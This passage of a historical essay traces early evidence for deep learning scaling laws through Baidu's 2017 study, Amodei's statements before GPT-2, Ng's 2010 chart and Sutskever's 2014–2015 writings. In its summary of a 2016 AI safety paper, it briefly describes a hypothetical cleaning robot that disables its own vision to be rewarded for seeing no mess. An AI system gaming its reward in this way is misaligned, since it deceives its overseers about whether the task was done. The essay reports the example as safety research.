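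| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error when data doubles | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4% | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 6% | 19% |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 8% | 26% |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% | 50% |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 19% | 51% |

The exponent for speech is steeper than the 0.22 in Deep Speech 2, probably in part because Hestness and colleagues let the network grow with the data. This keeps the curve from flattening so soon. They also counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. When they kept the network small, the curve flattened as expected. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

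"Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically" states that in many real settings, scaling up data and models "is likely to predictably improve the model's accuracy", which is a clear claim of both regularity and breadth. It recommends using the curves to set accuracy targets, decide whether to collect more data, and estimate how much computing power a given accuracy would require. Better network designs lowered the error curve but didn't make it steeper, so the paper suggests that researchers could compare designs on small samples with less computing power. Most of its evidence, however, comes from fitting curves to finished experiments, which is easier than forecasting the result of a much larger one.

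Baidu's researchers trusted the power law enough that when their language models began to do worse than it predicted, they took this as a sign that they had chosen poor training settings. Better settings usually closed much of the gap. This is excellent evidence that they believed in the power law, but weaker evidence that they were right, because a team that keeps adjusting its models only when the results depart from the predicted curve will tend to get results that fit it.

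Hestness and colleagues did not hold the sufficiency claim in this paper. They expected each curve to level off at some irreducible error, although they hadn't yet seen this happen in a real application. They also found the slowest progress in language, where they thought current models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". They saw immense potential there if someone could make the curve steeper, but they hadn't found a way to do so. A reader in 2017, six months before OpenAI released GPT-1, might well have concluded that language was the least promising place to spend money on scale.

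The Baidu team varied the amount of data and looked for the best network for each amount. With ten times as much text, the best network for predicting words had about five times as many parameters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied only language, but they linked the loss to model size and compute as well as data, which let them advise on how to use a fixed amount of compute. They mostly used transformers, whereas the Baidu team's language models were recurrent networks trained on at most 40% of a billion-word collection. Anyone deciding in 2020 whether to pay for a model as large as GPT-3 would have found the OpenAI paper far more useful.

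### Who discovered scaling laws?

In late 2024, Amodei's interview with Fridman revived an argument about whether Baidu had found scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a news report, quotes him recalling how speech models improved at Baidu in 2014. Baidu's published papers are much better evidence for its case than this recollection. Deep Speech 2 and the 2017 study both contain power laws, while Amodei was recalling the task claim, which was common by then.

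Diamos, an author of all three Baidu papers, has made the strongest claims about the lab's priority. According to his speaker biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, he "discovered Scaling Laws" at Baidu and wrote the first paper on them two years before OpenAI. The timing is right, since the 2017 study came just over two years before OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020. But Diamos is the fourth of the study's nine authors, and Joel Hestness is the first. When the lab presented the power laws at an O'Reilly conference in September 2018, O'Reilly listed Hestness as the speaker.

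Diamos's biographies have also changed. His biography in O'Reilly (2018) describes him as the lab's head of computer systems research, who had helped to develop its speech systems. It doesn't mention scaling laws, although the study was already out. He later appeared on the podcast The Brave Marketer as a co-founder of Lamini, which helps businesses build their own language models. The podcast's page for the episode credits him with discovering scaling laws and "motivating LLMs" (large language models). Another page for the same episode, Brave's *Building Your Own LLM*, connects the discovery with Lamini's product.

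The 2018 biography is only a few sentences long, so the result's absence from it doesn't show that he thought little of the result. The following year, in the abstract of a talk titled *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, given at a conference run by the chipmaker Nvidia, Diamos (2019) promised to explain why deep learning "scales predictably" with more data and faster computers, and mentioned both vision and speech. The abstract shows that he took the result seriously, and it is good evidence that he held the regularity and breadth claims before OpenAI published its laws. His personal share of the credit and the discovery's role in what came later seem to have grown since then. He told Big Technology that it was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. He may well have thought so in 2017, but he said it after language models had made scaling famous and after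 he had founded a company that depended on them.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "scaling". Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024) credits Diamos with discovering "ways to scale deep learning systems", which could refer to a scaling law for errors or to the engineering that lets many chips train one network. Diamos specialised in the engineering. He had designed chips and software at Nvidia before joining Baidu, and AIwire's *Baidu Researcher* (2016) introduces his research as GPU-based machine learning. The lab needed both kinds of work, but his engineering skill doesn't show that he was the first to see the law.

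Adam Coates may be able to say who measured what, since he was an author of both Deep Speech papers and Y Combinator (2017) introduced him that August as the lab's director. He gave a lecture on the lab's speech work. According to Summify's *Deep Learning for Speech Recognition*, a machine-made summary of the lecture, he explained that the best systems needed huge amounts of data and computing power. The summary mentions neither a power law nor anyone who measured one, but it could easily have left out a single slide, so we can learn very little from the omission.

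Baidu's claim to priority is strong if "scaling laws" means measured power laws that link a neural network's error to the amount of data across several fields. "Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) claims only to be the first known work to measure such trends across a broad range of tasks and models. It cites theoretical work from the early 1990s that predicted power laws, and notes that Banko and Brill's 2001 results appear to follow one. OpenAI's claim is stronger if the term means laws that link a language model's error to its size and training compute, which OpenAI's researchers used to work out how large a model to train.

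The papers confirm that Amodei worked at Baidu with people who measured the effects of scale and wrote about them openly. They don't show that he discovered those effects, and he doesn't claim that he did. Two years after Deep Speech 2, some of these colleagues published evidence for the breadth claim, which Amodei says he had come to believe by about the same time. They had worked from many of the same speech results as he had, so others in the lab could have reached the same conclusion. Determining whether he reached it before they did would require evidence of what he was saying and writing at OpenAI.

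## What Amodei said and wrote before GPT-2

Amodei had moved from Baidu to Google by early 2016, and he joined OpenAI around July that year to work mainly on safety. He spoke and wrote publicly several times before OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. According to notes from July 2017, he saw scaling as one of several possible routes to human-level AI. By May 2018 he was writing that more compute predictably improved results in many areas. On both occasions he expressed less confidence in scaling than in the hypothesis he now dates to 2017.

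### Risk without scale

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways a machine learning system could accidentally cause harm, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase in its way if its designers reward it only for finishing quickly, or switch off its own vision if they reward it for seeing no mess. It might also throw out something valuable because its owners can't check every decision, push a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or use factory-strength chemicals on an office floor.

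In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and his five co-authors gave three reasons to expect AI accidents to matter more in future. Reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, AI systems and their surroundings were becoming more complex, and people were giving machines more autonomy. They didn't list bigger networks or more data. They argued that a more complex agent would have more ways to cheat its reward, but by complexity they meant the number of parts and strategies, not the number of parameters. They also wrote that a system with the wrong goal could do harm even with "perfect learning and infinite data". Scale can't fix a wrong goal, but it could still make the system more capable.

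They did expect more data to help with some failures. One author had found that training a speech recogniser on several kinds of recording helped it cope with new kinds. This was presumably Amodei, since they cited Deep Speech 2 and he was the only one of the six who had worked on it. They also suggested that very large neural networks might partly solve the problem of models being too simple for their data.

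The paper supports the task claim for speech and leaves the stronger claims open. It doesn't discuss scaling as a route to general AI, but this is poor evidence of what its six authors believed, because they avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought led to needless speculation. In the acknowledgements they thanked Sutskever for detailed feedback and Jared Kaplan, later the first author of OpenAI's scaling-law paper, for helpful discussions, so at least some of them were already in touch with two people who became central to the history of scaling.

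*Transcript* (Conn, 2016), published that August, records a conversation about the paper between Amodei and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei praised the "incredible advances" of neural networks in vision, speech and language, but emphasised that nobody was near building a system with the range of human behaviour. He compared existing systems to small children who learn voraciously but lack common sense. He hoped that researchers would someday build systems with more common sense, and didn't suggest that making networks larger would alone be enough. His remarks are equally consistent with expecting scaling to close the gap with humans and with expecting new ideas to do it.

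### Two conversations in the summer of 2017

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview lasted well over an hour, so Amodei had plenty of time to bring up scaling.

Amodei described OpenAI's agenda as reinforcement learning across many environments. He thought supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, was too static. People pursue goals such as a doctorate or a family over many years while the world responds to them, and he said reinforcement learning was the only method "even close to capturing this". He had worked on Universe, a project to let AI agents practise on thousands of browser games, but OpenAI was scaling it back because the software was badly suited to machine learning.

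Amodei didn't mention training a network to predict text. He gave conversation as an example of a task whose goal is too complicated to write down as a formula. This fits the suggestion that he first saw GPT-1's early results towards the end of 2017. If language had already "clicked" for him by that summer, he had a good opportunity to say so when he explained what OpenAI was working on and why.

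Amodei also imagined combining neural networks with formal reasoning. His friend Geoffrey Irving had been using networks to help a theorem-proving program choose which known results to try next. In a more advanced version, networks would supply the intuition and a logical engine would check that each step was valid. Amodei thought people do mathematics roughly this way. This counts only slightly against the sufficiency claim, because he presented the combination as a possibility, not a requirement for general AI, and said it would still be a kind of machine learning. He said much more firmly that systems built entirely from hand-written rules wouldn't work.

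Two of Amodei's other remarks in the interview are harder to reconcile with a firm belief that scaling up known methods would be enough. He acknowledged that the final systems might be "different enough" from those of 2017 to make his safety research irrelevant. He also said that he probably wouldn't literally use reinforcement learning to build a system as intelligent as a human.

Amodei drew a different lesson from speech recognition than he does now. He told Wiblin that neural networks are "very unevenly powerful". For example, a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech might transcribe Americans perfectly but do terribly with British or Indian accents. Training it on a wide enough variety of accents would help. He had given Baum a similar example the year before. In interviews since 2023, he has described speech as the field where he saw models improve steadily.

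Both lessons fit Baidu's results. Deep Speech 2 reports that errors fell steadily on both ordinary and noisy speech as training data grew, but that the network trained on 12,000 hours still did about as badly on noisy speech as the one trained on 1,200 hours did on ordinary speech. Amodei talked about failures in 2016 and 2017, when people asked him about safety, and he talks about improvement now that interviewers ask him about scaling, so he seems to choose the part of his experience that suits the subject.

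When Wiblin asked how universities compared with industrial laboratories, Amodei said the laboratories had more compute, which had helped them attract talented people. He didn't say that more compute would keep making AI better, either then or when Wiblin asked whether there was any serious alternative to machine learning. He could have believed this without saying so, especially as he was there to discuss safety and careers. Still, the interview makes it less likely that scaling was already at the centre of his thinking, though not much less likely that he held the breadth claim.

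At about the same time, Amodei spoke to Jeff Kaufman, who was investigating the risks of superintelligent AI. Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), dated 4 July, summarises what Kaufman learned from him earlier that week. Wiblin's interview came out on 21 July, but in it Amodei refers to a paper from mid-June as about three weeks old, so the two conversations probably took place within days of each other.

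Most of Kaufman's notes are about the safety research Amodei wanted to see, especially on giving machines complicated goals, which he considered neglected. Only the last paragraph discusses how soon AGI might come. It might take a long time if it needed much more computing power or many new breakthroughs, but it might come soon if it needed only extensions of existing methods "and a lot of scaling". The risk would then be much higher, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to specify complicated goals.

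This is the closest any record from 2016 or 2017 comes to the sufficiency claim, and Kaufman posted it eleven months before OpenAI released GPT-1. However, the notes are a paraphrase, so "scaling" may be Kaufman's word. He also wrote "perhaps" before each route and gave no odds. Amodei evidently thought scaling and modest extensions might be enough, but he wasn't counting on it. That fits the even odds he later remembered giving in 2019 better than it fits his statement to Fridman that he had been convinced by 2017.

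Paul Christiano, the only other member of OpenAI's safety team that July, shared this view. He had argued in a November 2016 blog post that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Amodei could have got the view from Christiano, or Christiano from him, or both from discussions common among people who worked on AI safety.

TWIML AI's podcast episode *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei*, recorded a few months before its release in November 2017, introduces Amodei as OpenAI's team lead for safety research. According to the episode's description, he discussed robustness, alignment, Universe and learning from human feedback. The description leaves all five claims open, because a one-paragraph summary of a conversation about safety would probably omit any remark he made about the size of networks.

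### "AI and Compute"

Amodei's clearest public statement about scale before GPT-2 was "AI and Compute", a May 2018 post on OpenAI's website written with his colleague Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems since 2012 and found that, in the largest training runs, it had doubled every three and a half months and grown more than 300,000-fold in all. If it had doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown only about twelvefold.

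Doubling every three and a half months means growing almost elevenfold a year. Chips were improving much more slowly, so most of the increase came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

These figures measure how much compute researchers used, not how good the results were. If the results had been disappointing, the same growth would show only that progress was becoming expensive. Amodei and Hernandez addressed results briefly, writing that in many areas more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. They were making both the regularity and breadth claims, although their post has no curve linking performance to compute. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law provided one for language models.

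In the post, Amodei and Hernandez named new algorithms and data as causes of progress alongside compute, and noted that enormous training runs sometimes just expose the weaknesses of existing algorithms. They thought that the trend might well continue and that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018, but they didn't make the sufficiency claim.

Amodei's former colleagues at Baidu publicly made the breadth claim before he did, in December 2017, and supported it with far more evidence. Amodei may have come to believe it earlier, but nothing he published before May 2018 shows that he did.

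The table shows how the four most informative records bear on the claims about AI's progress.

| Record | Task claim | Regularity claim | Breadth claim | Sufficiency claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Supports, for speech | Open | Open | Open |
| Kaufman, July 2017 | Open | Open | Open | A possibility, not a firm belief |
| Wiblin, July 2017 | Supports, for varied speech data | Open | Open | Counts against a firm belief |
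| "AI and Compute", May 2018 | Supports | Supports, but without a curve | Supports | Open |

These records also don't establish whether he was committed to scaling, because they don't show him devoting money or staff to it. He told Wiblin that he worked mainly on safety, so he spent most of his own time on something other than scaling.

### The "Big Blob of Compute"

The document Amodei says he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", would fill the largest gap in this record. He told Patel in 2026 that it wasn't specifically about language models. At the time, he said, some people worked on robotics and reasoning as separate subjects, while others were scaling up reinforcement learning for games. The document covered all of this work, and he argued in it that clever techniques mattered little compared with a few basic ingredients. "I think I listed seven," he said.

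Most of the seven items Amodei listed for Patel have precedents in earlier records. Deep Speech 2 dealt with compute, the quantity of data and a technique for keeping the calculations stable. The accents example is about the breadth of data. Amodei also told Wiblin that reinforcement learning was a general method that could be used for walking across a grid, playing Go and perhaps even reaching human-level intelligence, which is close to the idea of an objective that can scale.

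He therefore quite plausibly wrote such a list in 2017 or 2018, but the earlier records don't contain his conclusion that little else matters. In July 2017 he told Wiblin's listeners that the most important thing for a researcher was to make creative, original discoveries. In May 2018 he and Hernandez listed algorithms alongside data and compute. Neither statement rules out a bolder private view. The first was careers advice and the second was written with a colleague, and people often speculate more freely in internal documents than in public.

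The version he gave Patel may also be tidier than the original. He illustrated the scalable objective with rewards for mathematics and coding, which have become much more important since 2024, and with learning from human feedback, which he had helped to develop by the summer of 2017. We can't tell from the interview alone which of these examples he wrote down at the time and which he added in 2026 to explain the idea. He also wasn't entirely sure how many ingredients he had listed.

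Amodei himself seems to be the source of what is publicly known about the document. One commentator who has followed his statements for years wrote after the 2026 interview that he didn't think the 2017 hypothesis was a later invention. That judgement is reasonable, but he offered no evidence from 2017. Gwern's description of Amodei as a believer in scaling is more useful because it dates from 2020, but GPT-3 had already appeared by then. People who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 may remember reading the document or still have a copy, and could say whether it contained the strong conclusion.

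Amodei probably did write something before GPT-2 arguing that scale mattered more than technique. "AI and Compute" shows that he was thinking along these lines by May 2018, and he would have had little reason to invent a document that former colleagues could deny having seen. Its date is much less certain. If he wrote it in the autumn of 2017, he reached a general conclusion before Baidu's researchers published theirs. If he wrote it just after GPT-1's release in June 2018, he had already published "AI and Compute" and could have read the Baidu paper.

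### Did scaling lead him to worry about AI?

Amodei's early public statements were mostly about safety, which raises the question of whether he became worried because he saw AI systems improve with scale or was worried already.

The best evidence that the worry came first is a meeting Amodei attended on 27 October 2013, a year before he joined Baidu, where he worked on speech. The meeting was about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the dangers of machines smarter than humans. MIRI (2014) lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. It describes him and two other guests as members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good. One of the other two was Jacob Steinhardt, later a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

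Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting. According to the edited transcript, he told MIRI's staff that he'd had "a lot of conversations with Dario and Jacob" in which they complained about the institute's strategy. Their repeated complaints suggest that they didn't think its purpose was silly. Amodei also told Baum in 2016 that he had known for a while about the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

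Amodei probably didn't get his worry about advanced AI from Andrew Ng, his boss at Baidu. Conn introduced the 2016 conversation by recalling that Ng had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The meeting doesn't show how worried Amodei was in 2013, or whether he thought human-level AI was near. Karnofsky was describing a disagreement about strategy, and a person can enjoy arguing about a distant risk without wanting to work on it. Amodei didn't move into safety research until he had spent at least a year building AI systems.

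The best evidence for the opposite order is Amodei's account from August 2016. When Baum asked how he became interested in AI safety, he began with speech recognisers that were almost as good as people except when there was an accent or background noise. He then discussed Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas, and reinforcement learning, which lets a system act directly on the world. He added that AI was advancing very quickly, and that "the more powerful they get the higher the stakes". He mentioned Bostrom and Yudkowsky only later, saying that he found their writing thought-provoking but that their scenarios were too far from existing systems for him to work on.

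On this reading, Amodei began arguing about the subject because of the people at MIRI, but changed what he worked on because of neural networks. Kaufman's notes show how scaling could have added to the worry: if scaling and modest extensions of existing methods might be enough for AGI, there would be less time to make it safe.

But in 2016 Amodei was also recalling events from one to three years earlier, and he had a reason to start his account with engineering. He told Wiblin that many machine learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators, and that he wanted to show them it could be ordinary research. That would have been harder if he had started with a meeting at MIRI.

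The problem Amodei described to Baum was that accurate systems failed in ways nobody expected. He didn't say that watching them improve with size had alarmed him. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote, even gave speech systems as an example of technology with limited potential for harm, because they only produce an output for a person to use.

Amodei's serious interest in the risk most likely came first, and his experience with neural networks then gave him problems he could study. Belief in scaling may have made those problems seem more urgent, but in July 2017 he didn't sound especially alarmed. He told Wiblin there was perhaps a better than even chance that people would see how to make AGI safe as they got closer to building it.

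This order makes one part of his later story easier to believe, because someone who already took human-level AI seriously in 2013 had a reason to look for signs of it in speech recognition. He would have been quicker than other engineers to suspect that the improvement was general, but also more likely to read a general pattern into a handful of results.

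## Andrew Ng and Ilya Sutskever on image recognition and translation

Much of the case for Amodei's early belief rests on a document that only he has described in public. Ng and Sutskever have better evidence, since Ng has a chart from 2010 and Sutskever has slides from 2014. Both men went back to these records in December 2024, when Sutskever received an award for his work on machine translation. Other material from those years is consistent with the records, but the records support narrower beliefs than a reader in 2024 would probably infer from the two men's accounts.

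### The chart Ng remembers

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, a letter to his readers written the month several of his former students and postdocs won awards, Ng (2024) recalls betting heavily on scaling when the idea was controversial and he was "on the fringe". He writes that the neural network researcher Yoshua Bengio advised him around 2008 to concentrate on inventing algorithms instead, but that small experiments at Stanford persuaded him to ignore the sceptics. He reproduces the chart that "most firmed up my beliefs", made by his colleagues Adam Coates and Honglak Lee, and says it shows that a range of models did better the larger they were. He remembers presenting it in 2010, and writes that if he had to pick a single reason for starting Google Brain and making scale its first goal, it would be this chart.

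*An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) includes the chart. The 2010 workshop version also includes it, so Ng's date fits.

They wanted to know what helps a computer learn to describe photographs. They cut small squares, six pixels wide, at random from unlabelled pictures and evened out the brightness and contrast. A learning algorithm then extracted recurring patterns, called features, such as edges at different angles. To describe a new photograph, the system measured how well each feature matched at every position and added up the results for each quarter of the picture, so 1,600 features gave 6,400 numbers. A simple classifier, trained on labelled photographs, used those numbers to decide what the picture showed.

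The chart plots accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, against the number of features, from 100 to 1,600. It compares five methods, each with and without a step that removes correlations between neighbouring pixels. Two were simple neural networks, and two were versions of K-means, which sorts the squares into groups and uses the average of each group as a feature. Accuracy generally rose with the number of features, whatever the method.

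Coates and colleagues then compared their systems with earlier ones on pictures they had held back. The single-layer systems in the table had 1,600 features unless otherwise noted.

| System | Layers of features | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, all-or-nothing matching | 1 | 68.6% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (a neural network) | 1 | 72.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder (a neural network) | 1 | 73.4% |
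| K-means, graded matching | 1 | 77.9% |
| K-means, graded matching, 4,000 features | 1 | 79.6% |
| Alex Krizhevsky's convolutional deep belief network | 2 | 78.9% |

Going from 1,600 features to 4,000 cut the error from 22.1% to 20.4%, enough to overtake a deeper network by Krizhevsky, who presented AlexNet two years later. But replacing all-or-nothing matching with graded matching raised accuracy by more than nine points without adding features, so design still mattered a great deal. It mattered less on NORB, a second collection of pictures, where all four methods in the table scored between 96.2% and 97.0% with 1,600 features. Coates and colleagues took this to mean that the size and layout of the network explained most of their success.

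### What Ng could conclude from it

Ng describes the chart accurately, and it supports the task claim for image recognition, but little beyond that. Nobody fitted a formula to the curves, which cover only a sixteenfold range of sizes and all come from one collection of pictures. The chart also doesn't show the effect of more data. On a third collection, with only 100 labelled examples of each kind of object, the same approach reached just 51.5% accuracy, and Coates and colleagues suggested that it worked best with large labelled training sets.

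The chart is also odd evidence for deep learning, because every network in it had a single layer and the best results came from K-means, which most people wouldn't call a neural network. The published abstract suggests that simple factors such as the number of features may matter more than "the learning algorithm or the depth of the model". In December 2010, the blog post *NIPS 2010* described the paper as "The Deep Learning Killer", the opposite of the lesson Ng later drew from it.

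Ng's reading is still reasonable. If size matters as much as the choice of algorithm, a researcher has a good reason to go where the biggest computers are. The two neural networks in the chart also improved with size. Coates and colleagues even recommended using spare computing power for more features, matched at more closely spaced positions, rather than for larger squares, which hadn't helped.

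Ng's other work from the time also suggests that he thought making networks larger was worth considerable effort. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng (2011) attributed recent successes in deep learning to "extremely large architectures". The number of parameters can grow with the square of a network's width, and they were trying to remove this obstacle to making networks larger still.

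Google Brain's first well-known project is good evidence of commitment. Ng and the Google engineer Jeff Dean used 16,000 processors to train a network on images. They announced the work in June 2012 in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* (Dean and Ng, 2012), where they wrote that machine learning could become far more accurate and that their team was therefore developing new ways to do it on a large scale. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Advances in Deep Learning, a Part of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the system correctly identified 15.8% of pictures when choosing among 20,000 kinds of object. That was 70% better than the best earlier system, which implies a previous record of about 9%.

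But Ng did not think size was enough. In The New York Times' *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012), he said it would be fantastic if researchers only had to run current algorithms on a larger scale, but "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet". He was discussing machines that can teach themselves, a narrower goal than human-level AI, so he was even further from believing that scale would be enough for human-level AI. This is unusually good evidence because he had just finished one of the largest neural network experiments anyone had run, he had a strong reason to promote it, and a reporter had raised the subject of scale.

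The 2024 letter doesn't contradict this. In it, Ng says only that he expected scaling to "drive significant progress", which someone can believe while still looking for a better algorithm. But readers who know what happened next may think he is claiming more.

It's harder to say how isolated Ng was. Coates and colleagues noted that researchers had given far more scrutiny to learning algorithms than to the other parts of such systems, which fits the advice Ng remembers from Bengio. But they also wrote that people widely believed large sets of features worked better than small ones, and that the rise in their own chart was "as expected". Many colleagues probably agreed that size helped but didn't think it should come first. Ng wasn't alone on computing hardware either. According to Understanding AI, Geoffrey Hinton presented speech results at a conference in 2009, then told Nvidia that he had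 just urged a thousand researchers to buy its graphics chips.

Ng's account of the exchange with Bengio relies on his memory of a conversation sixteen years earlier. Fei-Fei Li tells a similar story about ImageNet, in which a mentor warned her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Two such stories are better evidence than one that the field was sceptical, but both come from people whose projects succeeded, and success sounds more impressive when a senior colleague had doubted it.

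Ng gets one small detail about Baidu wrong. He writes that his team there found that performance improves in a straight line on logarithmic axes "as you scale up a model", but the power laws in Baidu's papers relate error to the amount of training data. After 2020 people began to associate scaling laws with model size, which may be why Ng describes the earlier result that way.

### "Success is guaranteed"

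On 13 December 2024, Sutskever accepted his award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, for *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which he wrote at Google with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) credit the paper with laying a foundation for later language models and report more than 27,000 citations.

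Sutskever showed slides from the talk he had given at the same conference ten years earlier. He acknowledged that transformers had replaced the kind of network he used, and that spreading its layers over several chips in a pipeline had been unwise. On the last of the old slides, he had claimed that training a very big network on a very big dataset guarantees success. He suggested that this was arguably, on a "charitable" reading, the beginning of the scaling hypothesis.

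The slide dates from the talk itself, not from his memory of it ten years later. NeurIPS's programme page, *Oral Session 4*, dates the session to 9 December 2014, and Microsoft's *NIPS* page lists a recording of his talk, so he would have had trouble altering the slide unnoticed. His meaning of "success" still needs checking.

He was presenting a system that translated English into French. One network read the English sentence and turned it into a list of numbers of fixed length. A second network used that list to produce the French sentence, word by word, until it produced a marker for the end. Guerzhoy and Sutskever (2016), in *Machine Translation with LSTM*, a set of course slides, give the quantity that training maximises:

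Σ log P(T | S)

S is an English sentence, T is its correct translation, and the sum runs over all the pairs in the training data. Training therefore raises the probability the network assigns to translations that people have supplied. This is supervised learning, and the network succeeds if it translates well.

The slide probably doesn't claim that a big enough network trained on enough data would be generally intelligent, though its wording allows that reading. In *Overview*, a second set of slides from the same University of Toronto course, Guerzhoy and Sutskever (2016) use the phrase "success is guaranteed" in a passage on supervised learning, and attach three conditions: a large enough network, a large enough labelled training set and enough money for graphics chips. They add in the next line that unsupervised learning, which means learning from data without labels, "is still very hard".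 Michael Guerzhoy taught the course and adapted Sutskever's slides, so the word "labelled" could be his own addition, but Sutskever attached the same condition in his own writing.

### What Sutskever expected from size

Sutskever's earliest relevant record is the 2012 AlexNet paper, which he wrote with Krizhevsky and Hinton. They confidently made the task claim for recognising labelled photographs, writing that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve their results, but they didn't estimate by how much.

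In an August 2015 interview, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), Sutskever dated his own insight a little earlier. As a doctoral student, he had worked with James Martens on a method for training deep networks. He said this taught him that a very large and deep network trained on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed", and that he then worked with Krizhevsky to demonstrate it. This too is a recollection, but he gave it before any GPT model existed, so their success could not have influenced it. AlexNet is also the kind of experiment that someone with this belief would run.

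Sutskever had an argument as well as results. He reasoned that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, yet people can recognise a face in a tenth of a second, so the brain must do it in about ten steps, and a network with ten large layers should be able to do the same. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports that he and Dean, both then at Google, told audiences that such networks could match people at any perception task that takes a tenth of a second, given enough training data. Both admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on results rather than theory. Sutskever didn't claim to have invented the argument, and told Beyer he had seen a version of it in a paper from the early 1980s.

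Sutskever gave the fullest statement of his views in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, an essay from January 2015, a month after the talk. He argues that a network has to be powerful enough to represent a good solution and that people must be able to train it. Large, deep networks meet both conditions, he says, so anyone with a large, high-quality labelled dataset should train one until it solves the problem. "And it probably will," he writes, "if our neural network is large and deep." This is a weaker claim than the one on the slide, which presented success as guaranteed. The essay's date is secure because ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015) quoted it on 15 January, including his explanation that neural networks had failed in the past because slow computers kept them tiny.

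The essay contains a rough rule for how much data a network needs. If each of a network's N parameters takes up 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) different networks of that size. By a result that Sutskever attributes to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, a network's error on new examples will be close to its error on the training examples once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible networks by a small constant factor:

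log2(2^(32N)) = 32N

So 32 examples per parameter should be roughly enough. If only four bits of each parameter matter, four examples per parameter would do.

This rule gives the amount of data that is enough to keep a network of a given size from merely memorising its examples. It isn't a scaling law, because it doesn't predict the network's error. Its threshold is also very cautious. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, so the rule requires 1.9 billion examples, or 240 million in its less strict version. The competition's dataset held about 1.4 million pictures, not counting the shifted and mirrored copies that AlexNet's creators made.

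Sutskever came close to denying the regularity claim. He wrote that nobody can predict whether a deep network will solve a given problem, although success on a similar problem is often a good sign. He also described training networks to tell whether a string of binary digits contained an odd number of ones. They learned to do it for strings of 25 and 29 digits but never for 31.

Sutskever was early in claiming that large networks would work well on many kinds of problems. His 2015 essay opens with speech recognition, object recognition, machine translation and language modelling as fields where they gave the best results, and he expected them to do well on a "surprising variety" of other problems. Baidu's researchers published their measurements across four kinds of data almost three years later. The essay also makes Amodei's memory of what Sutskever told him in 2015 more believable, since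 Sutskever was saying similar things in print that year.

Sutskever was known for this view. In a talk given while he was at Google and transcribed by VoiceTube, a researcher who calls him a colleague says he "keeps saying, bigger is better". But by then many of the people around him agreed. According to Google slides made no earlier than August 2015, results get better with more data, bigger models and more computation, and better algorithms help too. Sutskever told Beyer that "everybody knows" you solve a problem by getting a lot of data and training a big neural network.

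Sutskever and Ng also had different kinds of scaling in mind. In the 2011 paper that contains Ng's chart, a single-layer system beat the best deeper one once it had enough features. Sutskever thought a network got its power from depth, because each layer is another step of computation, and wrote that a two-layer network could do nothing good on object recognition. Someone who had followed only the 2011 paper might have built very wide, shallow networks. Both men can truthfully say that they bet on scaling, but they would have spent the same money on different kinds of networks.

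### What he thought was missing

Modern language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, so Sutskever's views on unsupervised learning are the most important part of these records. In the essay he called it "completely mysterious and incomprehensible in my opinion as of 8 Jan 2015". In August he told Beyer that he couldn't even say what people wanted from it, and that it had not yet made a profound difference in any important application.

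These statements are strong evidence against the sufficiency claim, because he was writing about the future of the field and explicitly named what it lacked. He listed unsupervised learning among the problems that "require extensive research", and didn't suggest that a bigger network would solve it. He told Beyer that the huge open problem was how to do more with less data, which is nearly the opposite of the approach that later produced GPT-3.

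By 2015, Sutskever had most of the ideas behind GPT-1, but he didn't yet expect them to be combined in the way they were. He told Beyer he was convinced that the explanation of unsupervised learning was "right under our noses". As an example of success, he imagined a computer that watched many unlabelled YouTube videos and then learned to recognise objects more accurately than it otherwise could have. GPT-1 used the same plan, but with text instead of video and language tasks instead of object recognition. Sutskever's translation system already produced text by predicting one word after another.

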